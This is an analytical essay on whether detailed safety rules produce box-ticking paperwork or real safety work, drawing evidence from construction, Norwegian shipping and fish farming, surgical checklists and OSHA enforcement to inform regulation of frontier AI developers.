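# Box-ticking compliance and safety judgment: evidence from hazardous industries and what it implies for frontier AI

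## Safety rules, expert judgment and what counts as box-ticking

Critics have long argued that very detailed safety regulations turn safety into paperwork, with people satisfying the text, compliance work replacing engineering, and nobody asking whether the system is safe. Legislators now face the same argument over frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced level. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Lawmakers have to decide whether to leave the content of those policies to the companies or to specify tests, records and safeguards themselves. If the critics are right, more detailed rules would add paperwork without making models safer, but if they are wrong, holding back would leave decisions about severe risks to companies with a commercial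 interest in releasing early.

### Four ways to write a requirement

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, which a committee of the main US scientific advisory body wrote in 2018, sorts requirements by whether they set a means or an end, and by whether they address one link in the chain leading to an accident or the accident itself. Combining these two distinctions gives four forms of requirement. The table applies each form to falls from scaffolding. The wording is invented except in the last row, which follows the US Occupational Safety and Health Act.

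| Form | What the regulator might write | What an inspector examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptive rule | Fit a guard rail one metre high along every open edge | The rail, with a tape measure |
| Outcome standard | Edge protection must hold a 100 kg person who falls against it | A test result |
| Management-based rule | Find every place where someone could fall, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and revise it | The plan, and signs that people follow it |
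| General duty | Keep the site free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury | Often the scene of an accident, and what the employer knew |

A prescriptive rule requires a specific measure, while an outcome standard requires a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to make, follow and document its own plan for finding and controlling hazards. One demanding type is the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A general duty requires the firm to avoid the harm itself and works mainly through penalties and liability after harm occurs.

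The National Academies committee points out that management-based rules are also prescriptive in the ordinary sense of the word, because they tell firms how to manage themselves. People often reserve the term for rules that require specific safeguards, such as guard rails. Management-based rules also generate a lot of paperwork, including risk analyses, written plans, training records and audits. Objecting to paperwork is therefore different from objecting to rules that require specific safeguards, and replacing a guard-rail rule with a duty to plan may well produce more documents than before.

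Different forms of rule require different people to exercise judgment, and at different times. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a research paper for the British government, uses the example of driving. When the speed limit is 70 miles per hour, the regulator has decided in advance what counts as safe driving. The driver and the police officer only need to check the car's speed, and neither has to consider whether 70 is safe in fog. If the rule is instead to drive no faster than is prudent, the driver has to keep judging what speed is safe in the current conditions, and an officer who wants to bring a charge has to make the same judgment.

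Even the most specific rule leaves something to interpret. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams give the example of a rule that everyone on a construction site must wear an approved hard hat, which does not specify who approves the hats or whether the site includes the office. More importantly, they observe that someone always has to turn a goal into particular actions, whether a legislator, a trade association, a company or an individual worker. A country that repeals its detailed rules therefore leaves other people to work out the details. Those people may know the work better, but they may also lack the time, competence or motive to do this properly.

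### Box-ticking and its neighbours

Box-ticking means meeting the wording of a requirement, or completing its record, without doing the safety work it was meant to secure. A foreman is box-ticking if he signs the daily scaffold inspection from the site office without having climbed the scaffold. The term describes this behavior without explaining its cause, since the foreman may have been lazy long before the form was introduced.

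Crowding out occurs when required safety work reduces people's effort, attention or motivation for safety work that isn't required. This is a causal claim, so it needs more evidence. For example, an engineer who used to spend Friday afternoons looking for weak scaffold joints that no rule mentioned might now spend them completing inspection sheets. Every sheet may be accurate, but nobody looks at those joints any more, and an auditor who compares the sheets with the scaffold will not detect that loss.

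Cosmetic compliance happens at the level of the organisation. A firm adopts policies, staff and records that look like compliance but leaves the underlying practice unchanged. The scaffolding company appoints a safety director, prints a policy on falls and runs an annual course, while its crews still work without harnesses. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), traced the pattern to American law, under which courts and agencies in several fields reduce or remove a company's liability if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. Its outward signs are easy to copy, and a court can hardly tell afterwards whether the programme worked. Companies that profit from misconduct can therefore protect themselves from liability with a programme that changes nothing. Krawiec does not treat all compliance programmes as shams, and thinks most managers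 sincerely want to prevent violations.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on American civil rights law examined how structures of this kind arise. According to the summary in *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, Congress had forbidden discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. Edelman called the results symbolic structures: offices, policies and procedures whose visible existence signals attention to the law. A symbolic structure need not be cosmetic. If our scaffolding company sets up a falls committee because nobody knows what "adequate precautions" are, the committee signals to inspectors from its first day that the company is paying attention, and it may or may not go on to prevent falls.

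These two accounts complicate the case against detailed rules. The employers Edelman describes built their structures because the law was too vague. Krawiec's case is mixed, since the federal guidelines for sentencing companies list minimum steps, but the reward depends on whether compliance is "effective", an open-ended standard that courts cannot check. More precise law might therefore reduce at least one source of hollow compliance.

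Three more terms describe different faults. Gaming means meeting a measured target in ways that defeat its purpose, including by altering data. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught after giving her pupils answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. Legalism occurs when enforcers apply a rule to the letter where that does not serve its purpose. For example, an inspector might fine a company for a rail two centimetres too low on a scaffold that comes down that afternoon. Safety clutter means procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer.

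### Two models of what a rule is

An older disagreement about the people who follow the rules underlies the dispute over detail. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety procedures and found two opposed models.

Under one model of safety rules, experts at the top work out the safe way to do a job and write it down. The rules are fixed, comprehensive limits on what workers may do, workers are fallible, and violations are bad behaviour for managers to suppress. Under a second model, rules are working knowledge. Operators are experts who develop local routines and keep changing them, and much of their skill is in adapting a general instruction to a situation its writer did not foresee.

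When a maintenance technician skips a step in a procedure, the technician is at fault under the first model, but under the second the step itself may be wrong. Neither explanation is a safe default. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of 254 publications, separates self-interested rule breaking from pro-social rule breaking, in which people break a rule to help a colleague or get the organisation's work done. Gill reports that managers tend to assume selfishness and to punish, often without success. But Gill also warns that whether a breach was constructive can depend on who is describing it. A technician who cut a corner to go home early, for example, has an incentive to call it expert judgment.

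In the second part of *Working to rule or working safely?*, Hale and Borys tried to combine the models by proposing that organisations keep written rules but put monitoring and revision at the centre. The people who follow the rules would help write them and keep them up to date through regular dialogue with supervisors and technical experts. Hale and Borys offered this as a benchmark for others to test in the field. Their proposal suggests that the choice between rules and judgment is partly false, because people who can challenge and amend a rule can build their judgment into it. This is harder with outside regulation, because a company can scrap its own bad procedure in a week but has to lobby the regulator to change a national regulation.

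### Five routes from rules to lost judgment

Suppose hazard analysis does decline after a regulator adds detailed rules. Several different things could be going on, and they call for different repairs.

When a firm is left to manage its own rules, it starts from the work, looking at which procedures help, which do not, and what nearly went wrong last month. Hale and colleagues argue that a large body of imposed rules shifts managers' attention to the regulator. Managers begin by asking which regulations cover them, and in time they lose the sense that the risk is theirs to manage. This argument is plausible, but it rests on a literature review more than on measurement, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which commissioned the paper, is generally critical of regulation. The same paper also reports that small firms often ignore or barely apply rules that tell them to manage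 their own risks, and ask for simple instructions instead. If a firm has never studied its hazards, imposed rules divert little attention from them.

Incentives shift effort towards paperwork even among people who are focused on safety, because an inspector can tell when a form is missing but not when someone has failed to think through a risk.

Complex regulations also change a company's staffing, which happens more slowly and is harder to reverse. They need people with legal training to interpret them, and those people seldom know the machinery. Hale and colleagues think technically trained managers should prevail over the lawyers when a company turns regulations into working practice, but that the lawyers usually prevail where the rules are many and complex. They cite an Australian study in which companies estimated that compliance took 25% of senior managers' time, though companies complaining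 about regulation are not neutral sources. If a firm funds its compliance department from the engineering budget, it does less analysis, even though each remaining engineer is as diligent as before.

Legal self-protection changes what people write and why. Krawiec describes well-meaning companies that add costly layers of compliance they would not otherwise choose, because the law treats companies without them harshly when something goes wrong. Companies write the resulting documents with a future judge in mind. An engineer who does the same may leave out doubts that a hazard record is meant to capture.

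Finally, loss of motivation concerns people who did the work because they thought it right. An outside reward or penalty can drive out a person's own reasons for acting well, an effect the economist Bruno Frey calls motivation crowding. In the standard illustration, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late collections at those six centres had averaged 8 a week per centre. They rose to about 16 while the fine was in force, and averaged about 19 in the four weeks after the centres withdrew it. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

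Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a very large fine would probably have worked, and their explanation of the result does not require that the fine weakened anyone's conscience. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and they learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels. The safety equivalent would be a firm that did more than the rules required while the regulator's expectations were unclear, and stopped doing the extra work once a detailed list showed it what was enough.

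Fining late parents had the opposite effect in a French town. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced fines at its 32 municipal centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had brought parents into a working group beforehand, justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, scaled it to income and to the length of the delay, and kept exclusion in reserve. Deschamps and Pénin credit those features, and suggest that a sanction of this kind may even strengthen the norm behind it, which Frey calls crowding in. Their before-and-after comparison cannot show which feature mattered, but it does show that a fine need not have the Haifa effect. Neither case involved skilled safety work, so both are weak evidence about how engineers would respond.

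### When required work displaces analysis: a worked example

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled the incentive route formally, using a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing. They assume that teachers put some effort into the unmeasured part of the job without being paid for it, since otherwise test-based pay could not draw effort away from it.

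A small version fits safety work. An engineer chooses an amount of documentation, d, and an amount of hazard analysis, h. Each unit of documentation brings a reward a, which rises when the regulator inspects records more strictly. Each unit of analysis brings b, which stands for everything that makes analysis worthwhile to the engineer: professional pride, fear of an accident, a manager who asks good questions. Effort is costly, and the engineer maximises

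a·d + b·h − ½(d² + h² + 2k·d·h)

The number k, between −1 and 1, expresses how the two tasks interact. If k is positive they are substitutes, and doing more of one makes the other harder, as when both compete for the same afternoon. If k is negative they are complements, and doing one makes the other easier, as when writing out a chain of failures shows the engineer a link that is missing. At the best choice, the reward for one more unit of each task equals its extra cost, so a = d + k·h and b = h + k·d. Solving the pair gives

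h = (b − k·a)/(1 − k²)

Suppose the regulator tightens the documentation rules, so that a rises from 8 to 14. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Relation between the tasks | b | h when a = 8 | h when a = 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 10 | 18.7 | 22.7 |

The same rule halves the analysis in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and increases it in the bottom row. Only the change within each row is meaningful, because the levels also differ between rows, as complementary tasks are easier to do together. If the stricter regime also reduces the engineer's own motivation, so that b falls from 10 to 8, then with k = 0.5 and a = 14 the analysis drops to about 1.3, a much larger fall than the incentive alone causes.

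Much of the dispute over detailed rules is about k, though people usually don't name it. Critics picture a form that someone fills in after the real decisions have been made, using time those decisions needed, while defenders picture a checklist or written argument that makes people think. Both kinds of document exist, probably at the same site, so there is no reason to expect k to have a single value across an industry.

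The effect of stricter documentation rules also depends on how much the firm cared to begin with. Suppose b is only 3. With k = 0.5, the firm already does no analysis when a is 8, so stricter rules cannot reduce it further. With k = −0.5, the same tightening raises its analysis from about 9.3 to 13.3. Detailed rules can therefore do the most harm where conscientious people face documents that compete with their work, and the most good where the firm is indifferent and the documents help. A regulator usually has to apply the same rules to both kinds of firm.

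A rule can crowd out analysis without making anyone less safe. In the substitutes case, documentation rises from 4 to 12 while analysis falls from 8 to 4, so the engineer gives up half a unit of analysis for every added unit of required work. That exchange is a pure loss if the required work is a form that nobody reads, but it may be a very good one if the work is installing a guard rail, which prevents falls whether or not anybody thinks about it.

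Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies also apply here. When nobody can measure the valuable task and the tasks compete for the worker's effort, the employer should weaken the reward for the measured task, sometimes to nothing. Or the employer can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. For safety work, this means a separate documentation team, though the two teams may then compete for the same budget. A regulator can also hire inspectors who can tell good analysis from bad, and so reward good analysis directly. In the example, raising b from 10 to 13 would bring analysis back to 8 with the strict documentation rules still in place.

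### Three questions for any case

Anyone who blames detailed rules for a particular disaster, or credits them with a particular success, has three separate things to establish.

Mismatches between records and work, such as people signing for checks they never made, are good evidence that safety has become paperwork. So is the loss of useful analysis that nobody required. Extensive records alone prove little, since careful and careless firms both keep them.

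When a disaster follows box-ticking, the detailed form of the rules may not be the cause. Cost cutting, production deadlines and inspectors who lack the skill to judge what they see can all undermine safety work under any kind of law. The paperwork may also have been produced under a management-based rule or a vague duty, in which case the disaster is evidence against those forms of regulation and we learn little from it about prescriptive rules.

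Decker found little empirical work that systematically compares detailed rules with broad goals, but he found examples of failure under both. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island concluded that regulation had turned operators into "rule-following automatons". New Zealand's goal-based building regime helped cause leaks in an estimated 42,000 homes, at a cost of $11.3 billion. Decker notes that some observers think governments switch between the two approaches in reaction to events, blaming the old one for every problem and expecting the new one to fix them all. A government that switches for these reasons has not examined how the same firms, with the same managers and budgets, would have behaved under the other kind of rule.

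## Paperwork and real checks compared: construction, shipping and surgery

Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named safety clutter in a 2018 paper, and most research on the subject now starts from their definition. The paper is mainly theoretical and describes three mechanisms by which clutter builds up. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, credit it with explaining this buildup but note that it gives little help in deciding which activities on a particular site are clutter.

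Duplication means that several activities serve the same purpose and the extra ones add nothing. Australian builders, for example, write "safe work method statements", which set out the hazards of a job and how the crew will control them. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports an employers' representative as saying that some of these statements had grown to 60 to 90 pages and nobody read them, so firms had added a short card for workers to fill in about the same hazards.

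Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting where it makes sense, as when office staff have to follow protocols for high-risk field work. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into a detailed procedure. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) mention a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

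Clutter persists because adding an activity is easier than removing one. An accident or outside complaint gives people a reason to add activities, but hardly anything prompts them to review existing ones. A consultant interviewed by Lim and colleagues described method statements that start small, gain a few lines after every incident or near miss, and end up 20 to 50 pages long. Managers don't risk being blamed for a later accident when they add a form, but a regulator in the same study said that firms keep old procedures because they fear being held to account if they change one and an accident follows.

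In their podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, Rae and Provan discuss contribution, confidence and consensus as considerations for judging an activity. Confidence and consensus matter because people on the same site often disagree about what a form does for them, and few can prove their view.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, the activities organisations carry out to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury itself. A weekly meeting about falls is safety work, and whether the scaffold holds is a matter of the safety of work. Safety work may make work safer, but Rae and Provan argue that it is mainly a performance. Because injury prevention is very hard to measure, organisations rely on evidence of activity instead. They also think organisations may need safety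 work that prevents no injuries, since a company that cannot convince clients and regulators that it is doing enough will not be allowed to operate.

The "Take 5", a short risk assessment that a crew makes before starting a job, shows how paperwork can replace a real check. Its purpose is to get people to stop and look around. Once the company wants a written record, completing the form becomes the task. Provan describes an apprentice filling it in alone in the truck while the others set up the job, then passing it around for initials. Provan offers this as an illustration and gives no figure for how often it happens.

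Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 experienced construction safety practitioners, and one researcher then followed crews through whole shifts on 11 active sites, for about 200 hours in all. They concluded that clutter is usually a wasteful part of an activity that may be worth keeping as a whole. They call it conditional clutter when a useful activity loses its value through poor design, delivery, access or use. Pure clutter has little value however well people do it. One of the study's examples of pure clutter, reported in the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), is treating the rate of all recordable injuries as a reliable guide to the risk of serious ones.

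The distinction makes clutter harder to remove than its critics sometimes suggest. If the fault lies in how a crew uses a risk assessment, abolishing risk assessments would remove the good ones too. Raheemy and colleagues say that a causal link between clutter and serious injuries still needs more evidence. Cutting documents also would not help a crew that has no work plan. Earlier research they cite found that serious construction injuries arise mostly where direct safeguards are missing or inadequate, or where the crew has no work plan or does not follow it.

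Lim and colleagues, at RMIT University in Melbourne, interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. One contractor said workers click "yes" to every control on a form, though some of those controls are missing on site "nine times out of 10, maybe 50 or 60% of the time". Nobody seems to have measured the gap between forms and site conditions much more precisely than that. Lim and colleagues add that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove the practices that people call clutter.

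### Who adds the paperwork

Much of the paperwork comes from clients and the auditors they send. One contractor in the RMIT study counted nine audits in 20 days. Another dealt with four or five external auditors over 12 months. Each had a different view of what the company's safety system should contain, and the contractor kept rewriting it to suit them. A firm that works for five builders may add five items to its documents for each builder and end up with 20 pages.

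The Australian government is one of these clients. Construction companies need accreditation from the Federal Safety Commissioner to be eligible for projects that the government funds. The Commissioner's *2024 Annual Data Report* (2025) states that more than 600 companies are accredited and that the scheme's on-site audits assure the public that they work to the highest standards of safety. Provan and Rae say the audits are stricter than what state regulators demand, in ways that add bureaucracy without adding safety. They also say that construction companies commonly name the scheme as the reason they cannot drop an activity they consider useless. Both sides have a stake in the scheme's reputation, and neither compares injuries at audited and unaudited firms.

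Fear of liability accounts for more of the paperwork. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that a business owner threatened with punishment naturally goes to a lawyer first. Union representatives complained that the resulting documents serve to shift blame, because after an accident the employer can point to a procedure and discipline the worker for not following it. One also suspected safety departments of producing glossy protocols to justify their existence.

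Detailed law explains surprisingly little of this. A union representative in the RMIT study pointed out that the construction regulations require a method statement only for high-risk work, yet companies write statements that cover parking the car and walking to the gate. Rae told the inspectors that Australian legislation mostly requires firms to understand their risks, and that the demand for a written risk assessment often comes from an inspector asking to see one. In practice, an inspector's habits can bind a company as firmly as a regulation. The remedy there would be to change what inspectors accept as evidence, for instance by letting workers explain the risks in conversation, without changing the law.

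Provan also said that nobody should have a choice about wearing a harness five metres above the ground, testing the air before entering a confined space that may contain explosive gas, or shoring up a trench three metres deep. These are prescriptive rules, and two of the best-known critics of clutter want regulators to keep enforcing them.

### Loose law and thick manuals in Norway

Detailed law does not fully explain the paperwork, since companies under looser law can have just as much. *How deregulation can become overregulation*, by Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, examines two Norwegian industries where this happened, shipping and fish farming. Since 1999 Norway has enforced the International Safety Management Code, which requires shipping companies to run a safety management system on every vessel but lets them design it. Fish farms have been under a similar duty since 1996. Both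 are management-based rules, and the law behind them is short and simple.

The researchers interviewed 10 ship's officers from six coastal shipping companies and 35 employees of seven salmon farming companies in 2017. The officers described owners with thin profit margins who bought the cheapest ready-made system likely to pass an audit. Consultants had often written these systems for larger vessels with more complicated work. On one ship, 23 binders replaced the crew's own simple sheets, though the crew later cut the system down. Officers on other ships did not have time to adapt each new system, so they kept working as before with a manual that didn't match their ship.

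Audits then made the manuals longer, because a company has to close every audit finding and a new written procedure is usually the cheapest way to do it. One vessel sailed the same route every time, and its crew did not write a fresh plan for each voyage. An auditor recorded this as a failure to follow the procedure, which threatened the certificate the company needed to trade. Officers learned what each auditor liked to see. "We answer what we know our parents want to hear," one captain said.

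Fish farms had more money and answered to more outside parties. Insurers and private certification bodies audited them more often than the government did and required extra procedures. Managers also feared the press and shareholders, and one said that anyone without a procedure for a task would get "hung" if it went wrong. But another fish farm manager thought the stricter private rules were good for staff because they made them think about the worst that could happen. That manager's farm had once received about a hundred points to improve at an audit and now received almost none, which could mean that its practices had improved or only that it prepared better for audits.

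Størkersen and colleagues show that safety can become paperwork without prescriptive rules. Their material cannot show how common the problem is, because they deliberately left out their interviewees' good experiences with safety management. Prescriptive rules might not have done better, since auditors, insurers and lawyers would still have been involved. A short official list written for small cargo ships might have told owners what was enough and spared them the offshore manual, but nobody has tried this on comparable ships.

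*When sea safety becomes unsafe* (Gardner, 2021) reports a small survey of seafarers that Gardner, a shipmaster, carried out for a university dissertation. Of the respondents, 87.5% found risk assessments useful if the people doing the job took part, and 83.9% said the same of standard operating procedures. But they objected to duplicated forms, maintenance plans written for some other ship, and safety bonuses that discourage reporting. Some described pressure to falsify records.

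### What auditors ask firms to correct

In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions that audits had told companies to take. Discussing the study on the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson said that audits were only weakly connected to physical improvements in safety, and that some were poorly suited to finding out about day-to-day work and its risks. Such an audit can fail without anyone noticing, because the company receives a good report and takes it as assurance.

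Correcting a document sometimes makes work safer. If a crane crew's lifting plan lists the wrong weight, correcting the plan may prevent a death. A tally of administrative and physical corrections therefore shows where auditors direct a company's attention, but it cannot by itself show how many hazards the auditors missed. Asked whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

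### Whether compliance staff displace engineers

Testing this claim would take figures for staff, budgets or hours from before and after a rule changed, preferably with the same figures from similar firms that the rule did not cover. The research on safety professionals instead describes their daily work.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed them for more than 240 hours. The team found that the professionals did plenty of administration, social activity and work to demonstrate safety to others, but found an absence of work aimed at reducing physical risks to workers. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers' aims came first.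 *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), an earlier interview study at an energy company, found a similar tension between safety professionals' formal authority and the influence they could gain through personal relationships.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a large safety department does a lot of safety analysis, but they don't cover engineers. A company that hires ten compliance officers and keeps all its engineers has spent more money without losing any engineering. A study of the compliance officers alone would look the same if the company had cut engineers to hire them.

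There is somewhat better evidence that paperwork displaces other work within a single job, as the multitask model predicts when tasks compete for the same hours. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that some weeks were about 70% administration and 30% time on site. Another had to take four safety staff off a site to do paperwork, and lost their influence on how people there behaved. Provan and Rae have seen supervisors go from spending all day with their crews to spending half the day preparing documents. All of these are recollections. The nearest thing to a trial is a story in Gardner's article about a safety manager who cut a safety officer's paperwork during a ship's refit to give the officer more time with the workers. The manager reported measurable improvements and made the change permanent, but the article gives no figures.

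Provan and Rae also mention design industries where companies now have separate teams for compliance and safety. They take this as a sign that regulators are becoming irrelevant. The separation could equally protect engineers by freeing them from filling in forms, and it resembles the split between measurable and unmeasurable tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended. The evidence that compliance staff push engineers out is thin, but the claim has not been refuted.

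### The surgical checklist

Health workers make many of the same complaints as builders and sailors. *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) surveyed staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding", in which nurses visit every patient at set intervals, as low-value. Opinions about a form cannot establish whether it saves lives, but researchers have counted deaths for one form, the surgical safety checklist.

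The World Health Organization introduced the 19-item checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, allergies, antibiotics and the sponge count. Trained surgeons already know every item. The checklist is meant to make sure that the team completes every step every time and that its members speak to each other.

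Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half. Governments and hospitals quickly adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of it.

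*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) then compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The hospitals reported almost universal use of the checklist, but neither deaths nor complications fell by a statistically significant amount. A year later, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al.) reported a trial at two Norwegian hospitals in which surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order.

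| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

The complication rates can be compared only within each row, because the studies defined and recorded complications differently. The fall in deaths in Norway was not statistically significant, but the fall in complications was.

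One explanation for the Ontario result is that staff ticked the boxes and skipped the checks. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason a checklist fails is that nobody really uses it. Urbach and colleagues could not test this because they relied on hospital records and had no observers in the operating theatres. Observers elsewhere have found that teams often skip checks. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) reports on 142 observed operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% completion of the checks due before the first incision. No team completed every check, and on average teams carried out 4 of 13. In British hospitals, Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations and found that teams attempted the pause before incision in 87% of them, but the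 pause at the end in only 9%.

Incomplete use cannot be the only explanation, however. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures and found that only 57% of patients received all six after hospitals introduced the checklist, up from 34% before. These hospitals benefited greatly even though many teams were still applying the checklist imperfectly.

The mandate may have mattered, because a hospital that chooses to use a checklist has its own reasons to make it work. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that trained and supported their surgical teams. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate within 30 days of surgery at these hospitals fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. But hospitals that volunteer for a long programme and finish it are probably better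 run to begin with, and because the programme combined voluntary participation with training, the result can't show how much either contributed.

Ontario's patients also had less to gain. In the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer ones, where the change could have been chance. Low baseline risk makes a benefit harder to detect, although Norway is also a rich country and complications there fell sharply. Three months was also a short time for teams to change how they worked. The Ontario result is still consistent with a modest benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but it rules out anything like the halving found in the 2009 study. That study had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were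 watching, so the true effect was probably smaller than its figures.

*The Surgical Safety Checklist and Patient Outcomes After Surgery* (Abbott et al., 2018) pooled 11 studies with more than 450,000 patients. With the checklist, the odds of death were about 25% lower and the odds of a complication about 27% lower. Results varied widely between studies, most of which were not randomised, so the averages are a rough guide to what any one hospital should expect.

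The wording of the checklist was much the same in places where it worked and places where it seemed not to, so the detailed form of the rule is unlikely to explain the disappointing results. Training, leadership and the reason for adopting the checklist are more likely explanations. Ontario also provides a crude test of crowding out. If the mandatory checklist had drawn surgeons' attention away from more important things, complications should have risen, but they stayed almost the same.

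## Inspection by the book in American workplaces, refineries and nursing homes

Surgical teams use their checklists without an inspector present, but inspectors enforce most safety rules. They compare a site with the rules and decide what to do about any violations. In *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan (1982) argued that American law had taken away too much of inspectors' discretion over that decision.

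Their opening example comes from the safety director of an aluminium company, whom they call Al Schaefer. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected his company's plants 30 to 50 times a year. It issued about 225 citations a year and fined the company $25,000 over seven years, or roughly $16 a citation. One inspector took a rule requiring a second exit in public gathering places such as restaurants and applied it to ten small lunchrooms beside a smelter. The lunchrooms had cinder-block walls and opened onto side corridors, away from the furnaces. Apart from the text of the rule, OSHA's only argument was that molten aluminium might spill into a corridor, start a fire and trap people. Schaefer replied that nothing like this had happened in 15 years, and that the $60,000 for new doors would reduce more risk if spent elsewhere.

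Bardach and Kagan did not check the story, but they wrote the answer they thought OSHA would give. The answer was that the agency and its state partners covered almost five million workplaces, and rules that fitted each one would fill a truck. Not all of the 3,000 inspectors were trained or honest enough to decide who could ignore a rule, and a company with equally good protection could apply for a formal exemption. Bardach and Kagan thought both sides were right. Schaefer's argument also has a weakness, because a second exit is meant for a rare disaster, and 15 years without a fire is little evidence about the risk of one.

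They call a requirement unreasonable if complying would not bring the intended benefit, would cost clearly more than the benefit is worth, or would cost more than another measure that does the same job. A rule can be sound overall and still unreasonable at most of the sites it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law requires a $6,000 exit in each of 1,000 rooms, of which 100 are dangerous. If the exits in those 100 rooms prevent $100,000 of harm each, the rule costs $6 million and saves $10 million, but the owners of the other 900 rooms spend $6,000 per room for no benefit.

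### Why inspectors lost their discretion

An inspector who could pick out those 900 rooms would leave their owners alone. But the law that created OSHA in 1970 required a citation for any violation that was more than trivial. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, trace this style of enforcement to American distrust of both government and business. Left and right each feared that the other would capture the agencies, so both wanted detailed rules, formal procedures and court review. Sticking to the text was also the safest way for officials to get through the next political controversy.

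Levin (1979), in *Politics and Polarity*, recalls that business groups seeking certainty also urged Congress to have OSHA adopt, all at once, several thousand existing safety guidelines that private associations had written as nonbinding advice. Unions wanted specifications that a shop steward could police. The resulting rules included ones on split toilet seats, coat hooks on lavatory doors and the number of knotholes in a wooden ladder. By 1979 OSHA had deleted about 1,000 such provisions, but Levin, who had been deputy director of President Carter's task force on workplace safety, considered the agency's reforms largely superficial.

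Bardach and Kagan worried most about how the 900 owners would react. A manager who has paid for pointless doors comes to see the inspector as an opponent. He fixes only what is on the citation. He also stops mentioning hazards that the inspector has missed, because they could lead to another citation. The inspector then learns less about the plant, including dangers that no standard covers. In the multitask model, this resentment would lower b, the engineer's own reasons for doing analysis that nobody requires.

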